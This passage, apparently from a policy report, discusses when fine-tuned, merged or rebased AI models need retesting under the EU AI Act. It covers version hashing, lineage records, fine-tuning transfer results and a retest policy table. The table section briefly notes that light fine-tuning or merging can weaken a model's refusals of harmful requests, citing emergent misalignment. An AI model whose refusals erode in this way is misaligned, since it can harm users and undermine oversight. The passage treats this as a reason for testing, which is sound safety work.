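The Commission could measure a model's behaviour instead of the computing used to modify it. In *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two approaches. A tester can compare the old and new models directly, using either their overall pattern of abilities or their answers to individual questions. The tester can also rely on indirect signs, such as how much computing and data the modification used. The European Commission (2025) acknowledges that this series of studies informed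 its guidelines, which use an indirect sign.

That limit is reasonable for deciding who has to keep documents, because if the duty depended on behaviour, every hobbyist would have to run a large set of tests just to find out whether it applied. But using the same limit to decide when a model needs testing would be a mistake.

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider has to assess such a system before release, and a later change may be "substantial" if that assessment did not anticipate it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers a vendor that significantly affects a recruitment tool's accuracy by replacing its language model with a newer version. Whether the vendor has to assess the tool again depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated.

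CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can therefore choose how broadly to write the first assessment. A broad assessment would presumably require more testing at the start but allow more changes later. EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028, and the Commission is still preparing guidance on substantial changes.

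### Keeping versions comparable

To reuse a test result, a tester has to know which weights produced it. Developers can give every checkpoint a permanent label and never change the weights it refers to. Anyone who has the file can check that the weights are the same with a cryptographic hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one weight does. People who use a model over the internet don't have the file, so they have to trust the developer's label. The label should also specify the system prompt, the safeguards and the number format of the weights, because changing any of these can change the model's answers.

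When the weights have changed, the tester can give both versions the same questions and compare the answers one by one. In the earlier example, a round of fine-tuning changed 15 of Wren's 100 answers from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The net loss of five could easily be luck, because a gap at least that large would occur about 42% of the time if each of the 25 changes were equally likely to go either way.

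The 25 changed answers may still matter, depending on how consistent the old version was. If it changed only three answers when it took the same test twice, fine-tuning probably altered its behaviour. If it changed 24, there would be little sign of an effect. A tester should therefore run the old version twice. In a long chain, the tester should also compare the newest model with the first one. Developers who choose training settings by how much ability a model retains should make the same comparison.

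Running a new test on an old model requires its weights, although saved answers are enough for repeating an old test. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models that it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This would let Anthropic run a better deception test invented in 2028 on a model it retired in 2026. The company did not promise that outsiders could keep using its retired models.

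A lineage record links these checkpoints. For Wren-Duo, it should list both parents, their training data, the merging method, each parent's share, and the tests each model passed. The makers of most fine-tuned models never become providers under the one-third rule, so the rule won't produce such records for those models. The AI Act also exempts many open-source models from its technical documentation requirements. Without a record, a fingerprint may reveal a parent, but it can't show which tests anyone ran.

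### Moving a fine-tuning change to a newer base

Suppose Wren's developer pretrains a successor, Wren 2. The law firm could repeat its contracts training on the new model, or it could try to reuse the old training by adding its task vector to the new weights:

θ_new tuned ≈ θ_new + (θ_old tuned − θ_old).

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested this shortcut on Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, each with eight billion weights. They took the change that Meta's tuning had made to one base model and added it to the other, without further training. The table gives some of their results in percent.

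| Model | Average of ten tests | Following instructions (IFEval) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 49.8 | 76.6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 55.2 | 80.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.8 | 36.4 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base + change from 3.0 | 51.2 | 83.3 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.0 base + change from 3.1 | 53.0 | 76.6 | 44.7 | 70.0 |

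With the older change, Llama 3.1 followed instructions slightly better than Meta's own tuned version, but in mathematics it scored about the same as the old assistant and 20 points below the new one. Adding the newer change to the older base raised the mathematics score to 44.7%, so most of the new assistant's improvement over the old one apparently came from Meta's newer tuning. If the law firm moved its old change to Wren 2, the limits of the old training could carry over too.

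The shortcut also worked for some languages. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. The Malagasy score rose from 27.6% to 32.3%, but the Sinhala score fell from 33.0% to 32.3% because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

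To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics data. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5% after it. When they skipped fine-tuning the last checkpoint and instead added the weight changes from fine-tuning the one just before it, the score rose to 77.1%. Adding the weight changes from the earliest checkpoint lowered the score to 19.6%, so coming from the same training run did not guarantee that transfer would work. They found that transfer worked best between checkpoints that were close together and had low loss along the line between their weights.

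They also found that a model with a transferred change can be a better starting point for further fine-tuning, even if the change was not the best choice. Their main experiments used models with the same architecture, so the firm should not expect the same results if Wren 2 has a different one. None of the ten tests measured whether the model refused harmful requests, which is one of the first things the firm would need to check.

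### Which old results to keep

Suppose the start-up has a folder of test results for Wren-Instruct and wants to know which ones it can still use. It is considering three models: Wren-Contracts, which had a light fine-tuning; Wren-Duo, which is a merge; and Wren 2 with the old changes added. A cautious policy could look like this:

| Old result | Wren-Contracts | Wren-Duo | Wren 2 with the old changes |
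|---|---|---|---|
| Record of training data | Keep and add the contracts | Keep and add both specialists' data | Start from Wren 2's record and add the specialists' data |
| General knowledge and coding | Keep if a sample of answers matches | Test again | Test again |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Test again | Test again | Test again |
| No dangerous ability found | Keep for now if the new data is unrelated and a sample agrees | Test again | Test again |

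Training records carry over because they describe the past. If Wren-Instruct was trained on a certain book, every model derived from it has that book in its training history, even if the model can no longer quote it. The other results describe behaviour, so later training can make them wrong.

Checking a sample makes sense for Wren-Contracts because gentle fine-tuning often does little damage, but the sample can't be too small. Suppose Wren-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1% of 2,000 test prompts. If the firm tries 300 of them on Wren-Contracts and gets three harmful answers, the observed rate is still 1%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.9%. With 10 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, it would extend to about 1.8%. A firm that can accept no more than 2% therefore needs the larger sample.

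The table requires a full test of refusals even after light fine-tuning, because of the risk of emergent misalignment. A result showing no dangerous ability is somewhat safer to keep, since training on contracts is unlikely to teach a model to attack computer networks. But that result can become outdated even if the weights don't change, because another tester might give the model better tools or a larger budget and find an ability that the first tester missed.

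Wren-Duo needs more testing even if both parents passed every test, because merging can weaken refusals or combine conflicting rules. The parents' results are still useful as a baseline.

After the move to Wren 2, Wren-Duo's scores are only targets. The start-up should also test everything connected to the model. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to other systems. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but a system that monitors patients after surgery could perform worse because its makers tested it with the old risk scores. The lease tool could have the same problem. If it sends a question to a lawyer whenever Wren-Duo's confidence falls below 70%, and Wren 2 is more confident in its wrong answers, fewer of those answers will reach the lawyer. The start-up would have to reset that cutoff, and it should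 keep Wren-Duo's weights in case it needs to switch back.
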